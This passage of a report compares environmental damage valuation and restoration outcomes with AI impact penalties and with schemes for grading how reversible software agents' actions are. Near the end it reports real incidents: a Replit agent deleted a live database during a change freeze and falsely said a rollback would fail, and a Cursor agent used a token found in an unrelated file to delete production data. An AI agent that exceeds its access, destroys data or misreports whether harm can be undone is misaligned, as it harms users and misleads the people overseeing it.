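The dispute was one reason NOAA based its 1996 rules on restoration. Jones and DiPinto report that trustees have since then seldom used surveys to value such losses, because good surveys are expensive and still controversial. The main exception is Green Bay, at the mouth of the Fox River, where paper mills had released toxic chemicals called PCBs. Removing the remaining contaminated sediment would have cost an estimated \$111 billion, so the trustees looked for other projects that people would accept as compensation. In a survey, residents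 chose between packages of restored wetlands, cleaner water and better parks, and they strongly preferred the natural resources to the parks. The estimates became less certain when the packages differed in three or more features.

Researchers used contingent valuation again after the *Deepwater Horizon* blowout. In *Putting a Value on Injuries to Natural Assets* (2017), Richard Bishop, Kevin Boyle and colleagues describe a national survey about a programme to prevent another such spill. One version listed oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreational trips. A second version added dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. On average, households would pay \$136 to prevent the harms on the shorter list and \$153 to prevent those on the longer one. The larger figure came to \$17.2 billion across the country. BP's settlement in 2016 included up to \$8.8 billion for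 natural resources, which the trustees based on restoration.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The most damaging evidence against contingent valuation comes from research that Exxon funded. Desvousges, Dunford and colleagues described it in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* (1993). They asked shoppers in Atlanta what they would pay for covers to keep migrating birds out of ponds of waste oil. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were \$80, \$78 and \$88. Researchers call this weak response to the number of birds *insensitivity to scope*.

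Defenders of the method blame the survey. The questionnaire also gave the deaths as shares of the bird population, from "much less than 1%" to about 2%, and a shopper could reasonably see all of these as small. In a 1997 review, Carson found that most surveys showed people paying more when they were offered more. But a rise can pass a statistical test and still be far too small. In the *Deepwater Horizon* survey, adding dolphins, corals and turtles raised the average by only an eighth, and nobody knows how large the increase should have been.

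Unreachability has a similar fault, since it gives a robot the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. The next table compares the bird survey with the AI measures on the puzzle with ten vases. The survey's figure is the average over its two tenfold steps.

| Source of the number | Effect of ten times as much damage |
|---|---|
| Unreachability | Multiplied by 1 |
| Bird survey | Multiplied by about 1.05 |
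| Relative reachability | Multiplied by 2 |
| Attainable utility, one goal per vase | Multiplied by 10 |

Unreachability is insensitive to the size of a loss because its formula has a maximum of 1, and a designer can correct that by changing the formula. People may be insensitive because they picture a single oil-soaked bird and respond to that image, or because they have a fixed budget for good causes. A designer who asks people to score the harm an AI system caused may therefore reintroduce the problem. If reviewers judge the loss of 2,000 photographs and of 200,000 in separate questions, they could easily give both the same score.

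### Setting the weights in an AI penalty

Krakovna and colleagues proposed learning the weights on different states from human feedback. Judging by damage assessment, designers could take some of those weights from repair costs instead. The suggestions that follow are this report's own, based on the evidence on damage claims and not on published AI research.

An impact measure can use repair costs to weight the loss of things that people routinely replace. If restoring a deleted file takes \$20 of an administrator's time and rebuilding a server takes \$4,000, the server should count 200 times as much, before adding the loss while each is unavailable. This also addresses the corrupted hospital database, where reachability leaves out the million-dollar cost of the one-step repair. Jones and DiPinto note that replacement cost is a valid measure of value only if the replacement happens and leaves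 the injured party as well off as before, so an AI penalty based on repair costs needs someone who will pay for the repair and an owner who will be content with the result.

NOAA's condition about small changes applies here too. Suppose an archive holds ten copies of a recording, and making a new copy costs \$1. A system that pays a penalty of \$1 for each deletion could destroy all ten for \$10. Any of the first nine deletions could be repaired by duplicating a remaining copy, but after the tenth there is nothing left to duplicate. The weight on each deletion therefore has to depend on how many copies are left.

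Repair costs also fail to measure harm when there is nothing to repair but someone is worse off. If an assistant emails a diagnosis to a stranger, deleting the message costs nothing, but the patient has still lost privacy. The people affected should judge how that loss compares with a day without email. The Green Bay survey suggests asking them to choose between outcomes that differ in only one or two ways. Their answers may not scale with the number of leaked records, as happened with the birds, so a designer could ask about one record and multiply, as long as the harm grows in proportion. The check that Diamond and Hausman proposed would also work here. When reviewers judge two harms separately and then together, the combined judgment should equal the sum of the separate ones.

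Other losses can't be measured in any common unit. Governments put a price on small risks of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay \$100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay \$10 million to prevent one expected death, and US agencies use figures of about this size or higher. Such a figure can help a system choose between two safe routes for a delivery van, but it doesn't show that \$10 million makes up for killing a particular person. For that person, no change could be larger, so the condition about small changes isn't met.

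Harm to a culture raises a different problem, because its members may reject the idea of exchange. *Economic valuation*, from the Queensland government's WetlandInfo, says that the usual economic framework counts only the benefits people get from nature, while many First Nations people in Australia see themselves as connected to it and responsible for protecting their Country. Paying for a damaged site does not fulfil a duty to look after it. *The crowding out of complex social goods* warns that pricing nature as a set of simple individual goods may weaken values that people hold as a community. If so, a designer could do some harm just by asking a community to put a price on its sacred sites.

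Under Baker and colleagues' formula, no amount of replacement makes up for the loss of a unique record, such as the only recording of a language that nobody speaks any more. Another archive can replace the building, the shelves and the hours of audio, but no new recording can add to what survives of that language. The gain $G_i$ for that indicator is therefore zero, and $L_i/G_i$ is infinite. Averaging the percentage losses and gains would hide this, because the other indicators would still give a finite debt. A designer can test any proposed substitute the same way, by listing what people valued in the original and checking whether the substitute supplies at least some of each.

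## How well environmental restoration has worked

NOAA's example assumes that the oiled marsh returns to its baseline in ten years and that the new marsh that makes up for the lost services works at full strength forever. If a damaged place never fully recovers, part of the harm that trustees counted as temporary is permanent. Such forecasts can now be compared with actual recoveries, because ecologists have followed thousands of damaged sites and trustees have tracked the *Exxon Valdez* spill for over three decades.

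### Recovery debt

*Anthropogenic ecosystem disturbance and the recovery debt* (Moreno-Mateos, Barbier and colleagues, 2017) combined measurements from 3,035 plots in forests, grasslands, wetlands, rivers, lakes and seas that people had damaged through farming, logging, mining, overfishing, oil spills and other activities. For each measurement, such as tree density or the number of bird species, the researchers needed a value near the start of recovery, a later value and a reference value. The reference was either the same place before the damage or a similar, undisturbed place nearby.

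The recovery debt is the shortfall that builds up while a place recovers. Let $X_r$ be the reference value and $X(t)$ the value $t$ years after the damage stopped. As a yearly share of the reference, the debt over $T$ years is

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \frac{X_r - X(t)}{X_r}\,dt.$$

Recovery debt is close to what trustees call interim loss, but averaged over the years and not discounted. The main difference is that interim loss is counted from the injury, while recovery debt is counted only from when the damage stops, so it leaves out whatever a mine or farm destroyed while it was operating.

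| Measure | Yearly deficit (95% confidence interval) | Average years since recovery began |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance of plants and animals | 46–51% | 22 |
| Species diversity | 27–33% | 16 |
| Carbon cycling | 32–42% | 24 |
| Nitrogen cycling | 31–41% | 14 |

These percentages are average deficits over the recovery period, not the state of the sites today. A forest that loses every tree and then recovers at a constant rate to 100% has an average deficit of 50%, and so does a forest that stays at 50% throughout. NOAA's marsh, which recovers completely, has an average deficit of 25% over its eight years of recovery. A large recovery debt therefore shows that the interim loss was large, but not that any of it is permanent.

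Moreno-Mateos and colleagues treated any value above the reference as damage, which raises their figures. More than a third of the 3,816 measurements involved such a value. This approach makes sense for a lake with too much nitrogen, but less so for a young meadow that has more insects than an old one. It resembles the AI impact measures that penalize gains as well as losses. Other choices lower the figures. The researchers consider their estimates conservative because four kinds of measurement can't capture everything an ecosystem does. The nearby "undisturbed" sites used for comparison may also have already lost some of their species.

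### Does repair work help?

*Restoration and repair of Earth's damaged ecosystems* (Jones, Jones and colleagues, 2018) pooled 5,142 measurements from 400 studies to assess how complete recovery was when last measured. It shares several authors with the recovery debt paper, and both started from the same 972 candidate articles, so their results are not independent.

At the start of recovery, the median measurement was at 10% of its reference value. It then made up 2.9% of the gap each year. That pace would close the gap in about 34 years, but recovery slowed with time, and half of the measurements covered no more than ten years. The sites rarely reached their references, and those that had been recovering for longer were no closer to complete recovery than younger ones. The last species and functions to return may be the hardest to restore. The older sites may also have differed from the younger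 ones, which the researchers could not rule out because they had only two points in time for each measurement and could not trace its path.

In the 400 studies reviewed by Jones and colleagues, recovery was no faster or more complete where people had intervened, such as by replanting, than where they had only stopped the damage. If this holds for oil spills, some of the money polluters pay for primary restoration does nothing to improve recovery. The actively restored sites had had less time to recover, but they had also suffered less damage to begin with, which counts against the explanation that managers intervene at the sites that need it most. Only 16 of the studies compared both approaches in the same place after the same kind of damage. Those also showed no benefit from intervention, but 16 studies are too few to rule out a benefit for a particular kind of site. Jones and colleagues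 recommend trying natural recovery first and intervening where something specific is holding it back.

### Between degraded and pristine

*Terrestrial ecosystem restoration increases biodiversity and reduces its variability* (Atkinson, Brudvig and colleagues, 2022) analysed 83 studies of restoration on land. On average, restored sites had 20% more biodiversity than unrestored degraded sites and 13% less than reference sites. These averages put restored sites a little over halfway from degraded to reference, though only 39 of the studies measured all three kinds of site. Biodiversity also varied 20% more among restored sites than among reference sites, so a single project could do much better or worse than the average.

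The restored sites had a median age of seven years, and the oldest was 54. Their lead over degraded land grew by about 0.6% a year, but the gap to the reference sites did not shrink measurably with age. This is weak evidence that the shortfall is permanent, because the confidence interval for the yearly change relative to the reference sites runs from a loss of 0.3% to a gain of 0.6%. If the sites gained 0.6% a year, the gap would close in a little over 20 years.

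The data may overstate how well restoration works, for two reasons. Managers may pick the more promising sites to restore, which would inflate the advantage of restored land over degraded land. Atkinson and colleagues also left out studies that measured only abundance or plant cover, so a site with every species present but few individuals of each would look fully restored. In the recovery debt data, abundance had the largest deficit.

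Restoration has worked less well for soil carbon. *Increased but not pristine soil organic carbon stocks in restored ecosystems* (Ascenzi, Hilbers and colleagues, 2025) combined 41 meta-analyses, which drew on 3,953 studies. Restored soils held 45% more carbon than degraded ones and 38% less than pristine ones. The deficit was 14% in forests, 28% in mangroves and 50% in wetlands. The overall 38% mostly reflects wetlands, which supplied 71% of the comparisons with pristine land. The wetland figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 14% to 87%.

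None of the comparisons with pristine land included the ages of the restored sites. A deficit of 50% after five years might be part of a normal recovery, while the same deficit after a century would probably be permanent. Ascenzi and colleagues think soil carbon rises quickly and then levels off, perhaps without ever reaching the pristine level, but they acknowledge that their data don't rule out a full recovery. Statistical tests suggested publication bias in some groups, including replanted forests. If researchers published successes more readily than failures, the estimated gains over degraded land are too high.

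Even a small permanent shortfall can outweigh the temporary loss that came before it. Suppose NOAA's oiled marsh stops recovering at 87% of its baseline at the end of 2009 instead of reaching 100%. At a 3% discount rate, the loss rises from 55.1 to 130 service-acre-years. If the new marsh levels off at 87% too, the polluter owes 7.5 acres instead of 2.62. (These are new calculations from NOAA's assumptions. They borrow the 13% shortfall from studies of biodiversity on land, so they illustrate the effect and don't predict the fate of any marsh.)

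### Prince William Sound since 1989

The *Exxon Valdez* spill has the longest record of any single claim. In November 1994, the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Trustee Council, formed by the federal and Alaskan trustees, adopted its *Exxon Valdez Restoration Plan* and a list of injured resources. According to the plan, complete recovery would take decades. The plan relied mainly on natural recovery for resources that already seemed to be improving. For the others, it put research first, because trying to restore a species without knowing what was preventing its recovery might do harm.

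The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Trustee Council last revised its list of injured resources and services 25 years after the spill, in *Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Restoration Plan 2014 Update Injured Resources and Services* (2014). Its web page, *Status of Injured Resources & Services*, still gives the same list.

| Status in 2014 | Resources |
|---|---|
| Recovered (15) | Bald eagles, Barrow's goldeneyes, common loons, common murres, cormorants, harlequin ducks, harbor seals, river otters, sea otters, clams, mussels, Dolly Varden (a fish related to trout), pink salmon, sockeye salmon, archaeological resources |
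| Very likely recovered (4) | Black oystercatchers, cutthroat trout, rockfish, seabed communities below the tide line |
| Recovering (4) | Shoreline communities, sediments, wilderness areas, the AB group of killer whales |
| Not recovering (4) | Pacific herring, pigeon guillemots, marbled murrelets, the AT1 group of killer whales |
| Unknown (1) | Kittlitz's murrelets |

The council also lists four human uses as still recovering: commercial fishing, recreation and tourism, subsistence, and the value people place on the area without using it. It says most of the injured resources took much longer to recover than anyone first projected.

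Some early forecasts were accurate, but others were badly wrong. The 1994 plan forecast that bald eagles would return to their earlier numbers that year, and a 1995 survey found that they had. The plan also listed killer whales as recovering. But the AB group, which had 36 members before the spill, lost 14 whales within two years, many of them young or breeding females, and had only 28 members in 2005. The AT1 group has fallen from 22 to seven and has raised no calves since 1989. It is genetically distinct, so the loss will be permanent if its last members die without young.

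The council also revised species' status both up and down. It classed Pacific herring as recovering in 1999 but as not recovering in 2002. It declared black oystercatchers recovered in 2002, later withdrew that finding because their numbers had not risen as expected, and in 2014 classed them as "very likely recovered".

The cleanup caused some of the damage. Crews washed oiled beaches with hot, high-pressure water, which killed clams and carried away fine sediment. In 2002, researchers could still measure differences between these beaches and the oiled beaches that crews had left alone. Jones and colleagues also note that restoration work can sometimes hinder recovery.

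A site can be counted as "recovered" even when some of its losses are permanent. Looters took artifacts from archaeological sites that the cleanup had exposed, and they disturbed ancient graves. The council acknowledges that such sites can't heal as a bird population can, but it counts them as recovered because the looting has stopped and museums now hold some of the surviving artifacts. In planners' terms, the damage is no longer growing, but the earlier state is unreachable.

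The list can also make the spill look worse than it was. Marbled murrelets remain on it because their numbers have not stabilised, but they were already declining before 1989 and have since declined equally in oiled and unoiled areas. The council thinks changes in climate and food supply are the most likely causes. But the list includes only ten bird species, although searchers found oiled carcasses of about 90 in 1989. Around the spill's 25th anniversary, an ExxonMobil spokesman told The Spokesman-Review that the sound had made a "very solid, complete recovery". Bald eagles and pink salmon have recovered, but the killer whales have not.

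The latest monitoring shows some further progress. Suryan and Hoffman (2026) report in *Gulf Watch Alaska Long-Term Research and Monitoring of Marine Conditions* that the oil no longer appears to affect marine birds. The herring fishery reopened in 2024 for the first time since 1999, with a catch of 399 tonnes. The spawning stock has held steady since 2021 at a little over 25,000 tonnes, which is enough for managers to allow fishing but far below its level in the 1980s. A marine heatwave from 2014 to 2016 disrupted the food web, which makes it harder to say what the sound would have looked like without the spill. Monitoring has also become less certain, because several of the lead scientists left federal service in 2025 and their colleagues had to cancel part of that year's fieldwork.

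After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, a species' recovery time depended heavily on how it lives and breeds. *Timelines and mechanisms of wildlife population recovery following the Exxon Valdez* (Esler, Ballachey and colleagues, 2018) suggests that such traits could help predict recovery after other spills. A female killer whale gives birth about every five years and has four to six calves in her life, so a group that loses half its breeding females needs decades to replace them, even in clean water. Harlequin ducks breed faster, but they feed along the shore where oil lay buried, and their tissues showed signs of exposure until at least 2011.

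### The wait before restoration

The compensatory work in NOAA's example begins to produce benefits two years after the spill, but real claims take longer. In Alaska, the restoration plan was adopted five and a half years after the spill. After the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* blowout, BP agreed in 2011 to pay up to \$1 billion for early projects, but the full settlement came only in 2016 and spreads the payments over 15 years.

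Habitat equivalency analysis can account for a delay if trustees foresee it. If the new marsh in NOAA's example started five years later, each acre would be worth less at a 3% discount rate, and the polluter would owe 3.04 acres instead of 2.62. With a ten-year delay, the polluter would owe 3.5 acres. The method cannot correct for an unexpected delay, because the parties have usually settled by the time it occurs.

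A project can also fail before it starts to work. The largest project in the *Deepwater Horizon* programme, the Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion, would have channelled sediment from the Mississippi into a shrinking marsh basin in Louisiana. Construction began in 2023. The state had spent more than \$500 million by July 2025, when it cancelled the project because costs were rising and the diversion might harm local fisheries. The remaining money can go to other projects, but the marsh the diversion was meant to build will not appear on schedule.

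### Offsets and the licence to damage

Unlike a damage claim, a *biodiversity offset* is agreed before the harm occurs. A developer gets permission to destroy habitat on condition that it creates or protects habitat elsewhere. Many governments require these trades to produce "no net loss" of biodiversity. In *The ecological outcomes of biodiversity offsets under "no net loss" policies*, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2019) found 32 reports with observed outcomes. About a third of the policies and individual offsets achieved no net loss, mostly in wetlands. None of the four forest studies found a success, although most of the world's offset projects are in forests.

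Even that third may be an overestimate. Most of the reports measured success by area, and the reason they gave most often for success was that the developer had to restore much more land than it destroyed. Projects like this count as successes by area even if the new habitat doesn't function. Moreno-Mateos and colleagues object to such ratios for this reason, arguing that if restored land falls far short of the original habitat for decades, more of it is poor compensation for what was lost.

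Critics of offsets make the broader argument that promising repair allows damage that would otherwise have been prevented. In their account, a regulator approves a project it would have refused because the developer promises an equal replacement. The replacement arrives late and falls short, so each approval leaves nature worse off than a refusal would have. Elliot anticipated this criticism when he wrote about mining companies that promise to restore a wild place.

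Defenders of offsetting reply that regulators would have approved many of these projects anyway and asked for nothing in return. In those cases the duty to offset adds habitat that would not otherwise exist. It also makes damage more expensive, which gives developers a reason to build elsewhere. Under most schemes, developers are supposed to avoid and reduce damage first and offset only what is left.

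Which side is right depends on what regulators would have done without the offset scheme. The syntheses can't settle this because they compare restored sites with reference sites, rather than countries that allow offsets with those that don't. The criticism is strongest where a project could not have gone ahead without the promise of restoration and nobody checks the result. It is weaker for oil spill claims because no one gets permission to spill oil, though an operator who expects repairs to be cheap may take less care.

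An AI system with an impact penalty is in much the same position as the developer. If the penalty is lower for repairable harm, the system will do more of it, which is the intended effect when the repair is real. But if the designer bases the penalty on how fully the harm *could* be repaired, and repairs usually fall short or never happen, the system will do damage that a more accurate penalty would have prevented.

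### Chance, time and shortfall

A measure of reversibility could use three quantities from the restoration record: the chance that a repair succeeds, the time it takes, and the damage that remains afterwards. Applying them to other kinds of harm is an inference from ecological evidence, and nobody appears to have tested that inference on AI systems.

An estimate of the *chance of success* needs a deadline and a standard for success. The next table uses the council's lists for Prince William Sound and counts only the resources that the council classed as fully recovered.

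| Years since the spill | Resources recovered | Share of those listed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 of 26 | 4% |
| 13 | 7 of 26 | 27% |
| 21 | 10 of 28 | 36% |
| 25 | 15 of 28 | 54% |

Counting the four "very likely" cases would raise the last figure to 68%. These percentages don't apply to a deleted database, where an administrator can estimate the chance of recovery directly by restoring backups and counting failures. There is still reason to distrust untested estimates, because recovery took longer than the experts had projected, and the company that caused the spill gave the most favourable account of it. An AI system that earns more reward when its actions count as reversible has a similar incentive to overrate its chance of undoing them.

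The *time to repair* applies best to things that have to regrow. The median recovery rate of 2.9% a year is useless for software, but a hospital that loses its patients' trust, or an office that loses its experienced staff, may recover as the killer whales have, at a pace that depends on how fast new members arrive rather than on spending. Slow recoveries are also easy to miss in an average. Bald eagles recovered within seven years, but the herring have not recovered after more than 35, so a forecast based on the typical species would have missed most of the loss.

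The *shortfall* varies most across kinds of harm. Restored ecosystems fell short of their reference ecosystems by 13% in biodiversity and 14 to 50% in soil carbon. A file restored from a perfect backup has no shortfall. If the backup is a day old, the shortfall is a day's work, and for a leaked diagnosis it may be nearly the whole harm. The ecological figures can't be used to estimate these other shortfalls. But in the recalculation of NOAA's marsh, a permanent shortfall of 13% more than doubled the loss, which suggests that designers should estimate shortfalls separately.

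A designer can't infer how complete a recovery will be from its speed, and a quick repair may leave more permanent loss than a slow one. Jones and colleagues found that ecosystems recovered slowly after logging, yet came closer to complete recovery than after any other kind of damage. Wetlands were among the fastest to recover in their data, but had the largest remaining deficit in the soil carbon data.

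## Grading the reversibility of software agents' actions

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a mail program or a database. Ecologists had to follow damaged sites for years to learn how often they recover, but an agent's designer can examine each kind of call in advance and try to undo it on a test copy. Three frameworks from 2026 grade these calls by how far someone could reverse them. Two use the grade to decide whether an agent may go ahead without asking, and the third uses it to work out how much an agent must redo when the user changes the request. None of them turns the grade into an impact penalty.

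### Four classes from database design

When a bank's database moves money, it treats the withdrawal and the deposit as one transaction, so either both happen or neither does. A single transaction is impractical for jobs that take hours, because other users have to wait. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga*, which splits a long job into short transactions and pairs each with a compensating one. If a travel agency's system books a flight and a hotel but then finds that no car is available, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. The airline may keep a fee, so the cancellations may not restore the earlier state exactly, but the agency can accept the result.

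Zhai and colleagues apply the same idea to AI agents and sort every action into one of four classes. The last column shows the consequences if the user later wants something incompatible with the action.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Cost of a change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file | None |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file | Usually small |
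| Compensable | Another action leaves an acceptable result | Booking a ticket | Unavoidable, such as a cancellation fee |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting the only copy of some data | The agent can't fully meet the new request |

The name of the first class is confusing. Programmers normally call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file is idempotent in this sense, because the second attempt finds nothing to delete. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, treat idempotence and reversibility as separate properties, and classify cancelling an order as idempotent but irreversible.

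Zhai and colleagues also define a task's reversibility ratio, $\rho$, as the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They infer that an agent that takes $n$ steps should expect at least $(1-\rho)n$ steps with unavoidable costs. This holds only if the agent uses each of the remaining tools, on average, at least as often as each idempotent or reversible one. With three search tools and one payment tool, $\rho$ is 0.75. If an agent searches 40 times and pays once, only the payment has unavoidable costs, but the formula predicts at least ten such steps.

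In their experiment, a user changed the request while an agent was planning an event, arranging travel or publishing a report with simulated tools. One method found the earliest compensable or irreversible step that conflicted with the new request, undid the work from that step on and kept everything before it. Another method started over. A language model scored the results almost equally, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, but the first method discarded 0.78 steps per run and the second 11.41. Neither could undo an irreversible step. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a better planner can't remove these losses once an agent has acted, so designers should either change the tools, for instance by adding a way to cancel, or leave irreversible steps until last.

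### Scoring a plan by its weakest step

Kang and colleagues' POLAR system replaces the classes with a score from 0 to 1. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down what would undo the change and gives a confidence $w$ in that entry. When an agent proposes a call, POLAR uses these entries to assemble a sequence of undo steps $\pi$ and scores each step $u$.

| Way to undo the change | Score $\phi(u)$ |
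|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | $w$ |
| It is reversible while some condition holds | $w$ if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it, with a loss $w_{\text{loss}}$ | $w(1-w_{\text{loss}})$ |
| None, because the call uses something up or has effects outside the system | 0 |

The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u).$$

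POLAR blocks the call if the score is below 0.80 or if it can't find a complete sequence. One irreversible step is therefore enough to block a plan, however easy the rest would be to undo. But because the score is the minimum across steps, it doesn't reflect how many steps there are. A plan with one step at 0.81 and a plan with ten such steps both score 0.81, although ten cancellation fees cost more than one. If the scores were independent chances of success, the ten-step plan would score 0.12. The scores were also coarser than one would expect from the formula, since the 979 plans that POLAR approved in one analysis had only four different values, from 0.81 to 1.

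Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They ran six small or mid-sized models about 150 times in each domain, with and without POLAR. The table shows how POLAR changed the average task reward, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Domain | Models that improved | Largest gain | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | 0.182 | 0.119 |
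| Retail | 1 of 6 | 0.029 | 0.242 |
| Telecoms | 3 of 6 | 0.053 | 0.060 |

Reward rose with POLAR in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. The largest gains came on airline tasks, from the four models that had earned the least there without POLAR. The two strongest models did worse on airline tasks when using POLAR.

These rewards depend on whether the agent completed the task, so they don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented. Nobody checked whether the 1,745 calls it blocked would have hurt anyone. In the retail tasks, it most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers may have been entitled to request. Blocking a legitimate refund lowers the reward without preventing harm, while the reward might not change when POLAR blocks a disastrous mistake if the agent was going to fail the task anyway.

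Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. Kang and colleagues tested a version of POLAR that recognised only exact inverses. Their airline entries contain no exact inverses, so this version refused nearly every change. Yet it raised one small model's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same tests. A weak agent that often makes wrong changes may score better simply because it makes fewer of them.

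The method also depends on complete entries. If someone records that a second tool reverses a booking but forgets that the booking also alerts an outside supplier, POLAR can approve the call.

### Three requirements for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five levels, each with a suggested rule for when the agent may act.

| Level | What recovery takes | Suggested rule |
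|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known action that reaches an accepted equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

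An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three requirements:

1. The system has recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made beforehand.
2. The party responsible for the action can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of every change may meet only the first requirement. The second makes reversibility relative to a party, as Pols and Romijn did for social change. The third rules out exact restoration after a disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put sending a message to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete it later, but Zhai and colleagues call it compensable. The right label depends on what the message contains.

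An agent can sometimes lower an action's grade by saving a copy first. If it can't confirm that the copy exists, the original grade applies again. Saving a copy never lowers the grade of a disclosure.

Waghmare and Sufi graded 536 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. Of these tools, 333 change nothing. Of the other 203, 115 have a draft grade of R4 and 31 have a draft grade of R1. The grades describe what the tools can do, not how often agents use them.

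Sufi then reviewed a sample of the drafts with an AI assistant and gave 148 ratings, of which 75 matched.

| Draft grade | Tools rated | Same grade | Higher grade | Lower grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The 51% match rate does not measure accuracy, because Sufi helped to write the paper and approved most of the ratings in batches after the AI had proposed them. Still, the disagreement is concentrated where it matters most. The review largely confirmed the draft ratings at both ends of the scale, but it upheld only one of the 31 draft ratings of "restorable". The differences came partly from assumptions about who might see a change, who could carry out the recovery and whether to allow for a failed attempt.

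A tool's name often isn't enough to grade how reversible an action is. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened a browser tab containing unsaved text in a plain text box, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

A grade also has no effect unless something enforces it. Kovalenko and Redchych tested this with a simulated office assistant instructed to ask for confirmation before any irreversible action. A program replayed the agent's calls and counted violations. The untrained base model made 94 deletions and sends without confirmation. Training on good examples raised the task success of one small model, Qwen3-4B, from 53% to 99%, but what it learned about asking for confirmation carried over only partly to a shopping domain with unfamiliar tools. Without labels describing each tool's effects, the model had learned to associate asking with the names of familiar tools.

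### When an undo erases someone else's work

In one set of tests, Waghmare and Sufi also tried to undo an agent's edit to a file after a second writer had changed it. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit returned the file to its old state, but it erased the second writer's work in all eight trials.

Similar problems appeared in a database and in Git, a program that stores successive versions of files as "commits". The next table shows what happened to the later work.

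| Agent's action | Later work by someone else | Undo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a file | Edits another paragraph | Restore the saved copy | Later edit lost |
| Edits a file | Edits another paragraph | Merge the versions | Only the agent's edit removed |
| Creates a database table | Adds a row to it | Delete the table | Row lost |
| Saves a Git commit | Saves another commit | Step back one commit | Wrong commit removed from the history |
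| Changes a value in a database | Changes another row | Restore only the old value | Later change kept |

In the Git test, the undo command removed the other contributor's commit from the current history and left the agent's commit in place, but the contributor's file stayed on disk. If two people had edited the same line of a file, the merge stopped and left the conflict unresolved.

Restoring the saved file or deleting the new table passes the planners' test for reversibility, because it returns the file or database to exactly the state it was in before the agent acted. Damage claims, however, use the world without the incident as the baseline, and in the file tests that world includes the second writer's paragraph. By that baseline, restoring an old copy is a full repair only if nothing worth keeping has changed since it was saved. An impact measure that uses the starting state as its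 baseline would reward the agent for erasing a colleague's work.

Because the tests were small and chosen to probe particular weaknesses, they show that an undo can cause new damage but not how often it does.

### Deleted databases

Real incidents show how unreliable a first judgment about recovery can be.

| Incident | First word on recovery | What came back | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The agent called it impossible | The deleted data | Same day as the owner's first report |
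| PocketOS, April 2026 | The hosting company indicated that it couldn't recover the data | Apparently everything | About two days after the deletion |
| Personal web project, July 2026 | The agent declared the database destroyed | Part of the data | Not reported |

The agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin during a freeze on all changes. According to Fortune (2025), the database covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but it did. Lemkin's posts about the deletion and the rollback, reproduced by LatestLY, are both dated 18 July. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already said a rollback covers database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, a recoverable loss could have become permanent.

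PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, describes what happened after the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem in a test environment on 24 April 2026. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups on that volume, leaving Crane with a three-month-old copy. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything newer.

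Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway initially indicated that the data could not be recovered. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Railway restored it within 30 minutes once its chief executive was in contact with Crane. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway engineer Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable.

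Railway could therefore reverse the deletion, but PocketOS could not. Railway has since changed the call so that a deletion takes effect after 48 hours, and customers can cancel it before then. Zhai and colleagues recommend this kind of remedy. The same call would now deserve a lower grade than it did in April, so a list of grades can go out of date whenever a company changes its software.

Railway's disaster copies don't cover every loss. Another customer, docrocket-mad, reported losing data to a command run inside the database in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The storage volume was intact, but according to a reply, Railway can't reverse individual database commands unless the customer has made backups.

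In the personal web project, a single setting made a routine command destructive. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026) recounts a developer's Reddit post about Claude Opus 5. The agent ran a command that empties a scratch database before using it, but gave the command the live database's address. This affected all 22 tables. Backups and other sources held much of the data, but the developer still had to rebuild the site and refill the database.

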